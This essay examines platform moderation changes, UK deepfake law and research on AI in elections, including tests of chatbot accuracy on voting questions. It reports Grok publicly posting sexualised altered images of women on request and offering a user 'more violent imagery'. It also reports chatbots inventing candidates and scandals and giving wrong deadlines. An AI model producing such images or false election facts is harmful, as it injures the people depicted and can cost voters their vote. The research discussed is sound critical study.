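On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it was ending its third-party fact-checking programme and moving to Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections. Judson (2025) introduced her response as "more speech and a whole bunch of mistakes".

She objected to two steps in the reasoning. One was treating any consequence for legitimate debate, even an "intrusive label", as censorship. The other was concluding that Meta should scrap its rules because they were prone to over-enforcement, which she called "a stretch" even if the premise was true.

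Judson seems right about labels, at least when a platform only adds a label. The post stays up, and readers get more information. But a platform can also show a post to fewer people, and someone whose post reaches almost nobody has some reason to complain of being silenced.

Her second point is harder to defend. Wrongful removals silence people who have broken no rule, a problem Judson had raised with MPs, and narrower rules would prevent some of them. If a platform cannot judge illegality at scale, as she had argued three weeks earlier, it may be no better at judging subtle abuse. She could reply that a platform should improve its enforcement before it drops a rule, but this works best where the rule is clear enough for a machine or a hurried moderator to apply.

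The next day she described it as "crushing" to read exemptions in Meta's revised hateful conduct policy that allowed specific forms of hate against LGBT+ people, along with cuts that made it easier to demonise protected groups. A general freedom to argue about sexuality and gender does not explain special exemptions for insults to one group. Defenders of the change could justify that freedom by saying that these are matters of political dispute and that people should be free to express opinions others find hateful. The change was probably more serious for the people Judson had studied than the end of fact-checking, because a rule against hateful conduct could cover abuse that made no checkable claim.

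Meta's changes followed similar ones at X. Fernando (2024) reported that experts saw X's changes as a step back from the progress platforms had made against political disinformation since 2016.

### Chatbots and deepfakes in British law

Judson made one of her few direct comments on AI companies a week after the Meta announcement. She wrote that it would be "lovely" if the companies had to show that they met high standards, both in how they developed their systems and what they produced, in return for guaranteed access to data and energy. She did not say what the standards should be.

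British law has since become stricter about one kind of AI output. From 2025, X users could reply to a photograph of a woman with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered image. AllSides' *UK investigates Musk's X over Grok deepfake concerns* (2026) reported that Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had failed in its duty to protect people in the UK from illegal content. The government said that a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes would come into force the same week. Opening an investigation does not establish a breach, but it shows that Ofcom thought X's duties could extend to images made by its own chatbot. It is weaker evidence of how Ofcom would treat a text answer that only one voter sees.

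The new offence suits a law built around illegal content, because a regulator can apply it without deciding whether anyone was deceived. It does not cover a fake recording of a party leader swearing at staff. Such a political deepfake is illegal only if it breaks some other law. Otherwise it falls outside the risk assessments that Judson had criticised. Much of what chatbots write falls outside them for the same reason. In the report on its climate test, Global Witness conceded that Grok had drafted nothing obviously illegal, although the chatbot had offered to add "more violent imagery" to a user's posts.

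## Whether fears about deepfakes were overstated

Judson does not seem to have said publicly whether the warnings about deepfakes before the 2024 elections were exaggerated. No such statement has been found in her interviews or articles from 2023 onward. *Synthetic Politics*, which she co-wrote, comes closest. It argues that synthetic content endangered truth, equality and non-violence, and that some of the risks needed urgent action, but it does not predict that a deepfake would decide an election. A finding that synthetic content had little effect in 2024 would make the urgency look misplaced, but would not contradict the report.

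People who argue about whether the fears were overstated often have different fears in mind. One is that a deepfake might change who wins an election. Another is that it might mislead some voters without changing the result. A third is that people who know deepfakes exist might start to doubt genuine recordings. A fourth, which doesn't involve deepfakes, is that chatbots might give voters wrong information. The evidence is thinnest on election results and best on chatbots.

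### Changing election results

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated generative AI's effect on the 2024 elections. They give five reasons: mass persuasion is hard, audiences are hard to reach, AI-driven voter targeting has had limited use and effect, social and personal circumstances do more to shape votes, and people are selective about whom they trust.

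The argument that fears about deepfakes were overstated rests mostly on evidence that voters are hard to persuade. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, but Simon and Altay collect research showing that such spending changes few minds. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine experiments of their own also averaged zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and detected only small effects on turnout. A third team removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no measurable effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates. If hundreds of ads have so little effect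 on persuadable voters, a single fake recording is unlikely to have much more.

An advertisement differs from a deepfake, however, because viewers know that an ad comes from a campaign and can discount it, whereas a convincing fake appears to show a fact about the candidate. Simon and Altay cite research that partly answers this objection. It found that fact-checks reliably correct people's beliefs about a claim but hardly change their feelings about the politician or how they intend to vote. If correcting a false belief has little effect on how people vote, creating one may also have little effect. This seems a safer assumption for a famous politician than for a council candidate whom voters have barely heard of.

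The second reason is that a fake has to compete for attention with everything else on a voter's phone. Studies find that exposure to online misinformation is low overall and concentrated in a small group who look for it. False material is also already plentiful and easy to make, since anyone can put a misleading caption on an old photograph, so a larger supply does not by itself create more consumers. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have a stronger effect when little other information circulates about a subject.

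Simon and Altay's case looks weaker on targeting, the fear that a language model will write each voter the message most likely to persuade them. The research they cite finds that these models are persuasive, though not necessarily more so than the best existing messages, and that it costs more to get people to engage with them. But some of the same research shows that talking to a chatbot can significantly change opinions on conspiracy theories, vaccination and climate change. Simon and Altay suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying accurate facts. They concede that a model can also select facts to support a dubious position, and that the participants in these experiments were paid.

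Their last two reasons are about voters. Party loyalty often forms early in life and shapes how people interpret later news. Most people also rely on a few trusted sources for politics, and those sources would lose their audience if competitors caught them passing off fakes. Only 7% of people in one 2024 survey used generative AI for news and information about politics, though that figure is probably out of date.

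Critics can still say that a fake could matter in one place even if the average effect across a country is zero. Byline Times (2026) reported that nine wards in that year's local elections were won by a single vote, so disinformation would not need to shift thousands of votes to be decisive. That arithmetic is right, but rain or a volunteer driving people to the polls could also decide such a close race, and nobody could say afterwards which of them did. The article's example is a Reform UK leaflet in Chelmsford with a bar chart drawn out of proportion. Making such a chart doesn't require AI, which is more or less what Simon and Altay had argued.

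Fakes released late in a campaign are a better objection to the view that these fears were overstated. Phillips, in *The Misinfo Election*, written ahead of the 2024 British general election, imagined polling-day hoaxes about a fire, a flood or a bomb threat that kept people away from their polling station. Persuasion experiments are of very little use in assessing this risk, because a voter who stays at home out of fear has not changed her mind about anything. A fake released just before the vote can also leave too little time to check it, as the Slovak clips nearly did.

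The tools have also improved. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, noted that they had evolved rapidly since the 2024 elections, from which Simon and Altay drew much of their evidence. Before the May 2026 elections, experts and politicians told PoliticsHome that they now worried less about one viral deepfake than about an "industrial-scale flood" of synthetic content. These changes are a good reason not to treat 2024 as a guide to every later election. They do less to weaken the arguments about persuasion and attention, since neither depended on the fakes looking bad, and a flood makes it harder for any single fake to get noticed.

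There is no good evidence that deepfakes changed a national election result in 2024. This weakens the most dramatic fear of the time, although the Demos group had never quite stated that fear.

### Misleading some voters

Some people did believe the early fakes, though nobody counted how many. Phillips thought that neither the Slovak clips nor the recording of Keir Starmer was very hard to recognise as fake, but wrote that "a bunch of people believed it anyway". Full Fact reached a less confident verdict on the Starmer clip.

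Others spread a fake without being fooled by it. In 2023 an AI-generated recording seemed to capture Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, speaking with contempt about Remembrance weekend. Khan said it could have led to serious disorder. According to the London Review of Books, when the BBC confronted an influencer who had shared the recording, he accepted that it was fake but said, "It's what we all know Sadiq thinks." A correction was useless against that defence, as it would have been against many of the insults that Judson and her colleagues collected in 2020.

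The best-known attempt to measure exposure is a poll by Demos and the polling company Opinium. They surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before the local and devolved elections, and weighted the answers to match the population, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. Cooke (2026) reported that 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated video, audio clip or image about a candidate or politician in the run-up to the vote. About 16% said they had seen more than five, and 39% were unsure whether they had seen any. Headlines reported the 30% as 16.5 million adults who "saw political deepfakes".

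The survey cannot establish how many people encountered a deepfake, because respondents could report only what they recognised as one. It would miss people who were fooled by a fake and count people who mistook a genuine clip for one. Both mistakes were probably common, because more respondents doubted their ability to spot a deepfake (43%) than were confident in it (38%). The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the reported 30%.

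The category could also include obvious jokes. Donald Trump was the most common subject, named by 45%, ahead of Starmer on 36% and Nigel Farage on 27%. (These are presumably shares of the people who had seen a deepfake, since 45% is more than 30%.) Trump was not standing in the British council elections, so some of this material probably had little to do with them. Among people who had seen political deepfakes, 56% said the content showed its subject in a negative light, but that could be true of a hostile cartoon as well as a forged confession.

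Exposure to a deepfake is also not the same as harm. If anything, the people who told Opinium they had seen a deepfake had not been deceived by it, at least by the time they answered. The poll supports the Demos group's expectation that synthetic content would become a normal part of politics, but it only weakly supports their worry about truth, which depends on people believing what they see. The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, has begun piloting detection software that may give a count that doesn't rely on people's memories, although such software also makes mistakes. In May 2026 Cooke reported that findings were at least six months away.

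### Doubting genuine material

Phillips suggested that the greatest risk might be that people "stop believing real things". There is some evidence of this from the American presidential election, in a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. *Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024) examined a random sample of 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the election and mentioned AI. When users judged whether content was authentic, they were wrong in 52% of cases. They mistook genuine content for fake more often than the reverse, though the study gives no separate figure for each mistake. Of the posts that did not mention a specific item, about 45% accused a candidate, party or group of voters of systematically using AI to deceive.

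A user on X posted a video in which a detection tool appeared to rate the audio of a phone call from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris as 98% likely to be AI-generated. The post drew five million views. The company behind the tool said the user had run a different clip through it. People who wanted to dismiss the call could now cite what looked like a technical test. Another user similarly posted a screenshot showing a 92% chance that a photograph of a Harris rally was AI-generated, although several fact-checking organisations had found the photograph authentic.

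The 52% comes from a sample of posts, not voters, and a prolific user could have written several. More importantly, every post in the sample mentioned AI. Someone who sees a genuine photograph of a rally and believes it has no reason to bring AI up, so the sample leaves out most cases where people judged correctly. The write-up is also careless in places, giving the share of mistaken users who had tried detection tools or other checking methods as 13% in one passage and 58% in another. The study shows that people were dismissing real material as AI-made and that some of these dismissals spread widely, but not how common the habit was among Americans.

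It is also weaker evidence for the liar's dividend than Jacobs and colleagues suggest. They use the term for a general loss of faith in the information ecosystem, which need not benefit anyone in particular. Most of their examples involve partisans who refuse to believe good news about the other side. This may be just as harmful, but partisans have long done it, and they can now use AI as an excuse.

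Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis, co-written by Altay, of 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that people are good at telling false news from true, but that when they make mistakes, they tend to reject true news. Warnings about deepfakes could plausibly make this worse, so the finding supports concern about such warnings better than it supports Simon and Altay's general reassurance. They also think that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy, and Phillips had made a similar point before the British election. Demos was therefore perhaps unwise to announce a "democratic emergency" based on its poll.

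This evidence supports the general worry in the 2024 report that synthetic content would make political information more confusing, but it counts against the proposal to let users flag suspected AI content. If users are wrong about half the time when they question whether something is AI-generated, they would flag a lot of genuine material.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

Enough voters now use chatbots for the chatbots' mistakes to matter. In the Opinium poll, 20% of UK adults said they had used a chatbot or AI search service to find information about the May 2026 elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The poll also found that 49% did not trust chatbots for this purpose, the same share as for social media.

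For *Electoral Hallucinations*, Demos researchers put 75 questions about three Scottish constituencies to each of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on 27 March 2026, according to Robinson and Chambers's newsletter article *The New Election Threat* (2026). Of the responses, 34.1% contained a factual error, and about a quarter of those were entirely inaccurate. The services gave a wrong date for the election, said that voters needed identification when they did not, and invented a candidate. They also made up an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal, although nobody had set out to smear anyone.

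Error rates ranged from 9% of responses for Grok to 56.4% for Replika, a companionship app that few people would use for election information. Gemini made errors in 21.8% of its responses and ChatGPT in 46.2%. Grok's low rate is surprising given its record in 2024, but a one-day test of factual questions might not bring out the toxic claims that Global Witness had found.

Forum AI found a similar error rate when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also found that 90% of these answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure is less informative because it depends on what the testers counted as bias.

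ISD's study is the most detailed of the four. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states in June 2026, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. For each state, fifteen questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask about registering or voting. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or non-citizens voting.

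On the ordinary questions in English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta all scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's model twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late.

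Most errors were less dramatic than that and harder for a voter to catch. For Arizona, every model except Gemini gave the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a postal ballot as five business days after the election. A temporary change in the law had made it five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the answer could miss the deadline and lose their vote. The models also did worse when users didn't know to ask about a rule that mattered. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can accept a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the testers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses explained the signature check. Only 9 of 36 responses to three broader questions about postal voting mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

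The models did much better on the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and affirming it in about 1%. This weakens the fear that chatbots will readily agree with any conspiracy theory a user raises, at least where fact-checkers have already covered it. However, five of the six models failed to refute a less concrete claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues call their findings a best case, since each conversation lasted a single turn and a persistent user might eventually get a model to affirm a false claim.

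They also chose states with recent legal changes and disputes, where mistakes were more likely, and asked each question only once. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the election safeguards in the apps that voters use.

That last limitation was disputed in the autumn. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the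 web version, which answers most of the objection if the two sets of questions were alike. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The four tests produced very different rates, which fall into two pairs. ISD's 12% and the 14% that McQue reported both come from questions about how to vote in America, which official websites cover extensively. Demos also asked about candidates in individual constituencies, on whom less information is available, and Forum AI may have used a stricter or broader definition of error. Like the Grok tests of 2024, these four do not measure how many voters a chatbot misled.

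An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to measuring the effect on people. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 2,858 participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. People who used chatbots ended up better informed even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

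This finding is compatible with the error rates. AISI tested large national issues, which appear often in training text, and did not ask about deadlines or local candidates. A voter could learn a lot about immigration from a chatbot and still post her ballot too late because it gave her the wrong deadline. The four accuracy tests also do not compare chatbots with the sources voters would otherwise have used, such as search engines, which could lead them to out-of-date pages.

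More than two years after the 2024 report, and even with much stronger models, its best-supported worry is that chatbots give wrong information about elections. ISD's results also raise a concern about equality that is unrelated to fakes or abuse. When the testers asked the ordinary questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete responses fell from 71% to 55%, and every model did worse. Most of the difference came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. A Spanish-speaking voter would have no way to know that asking in English might have brought a fuller answer.
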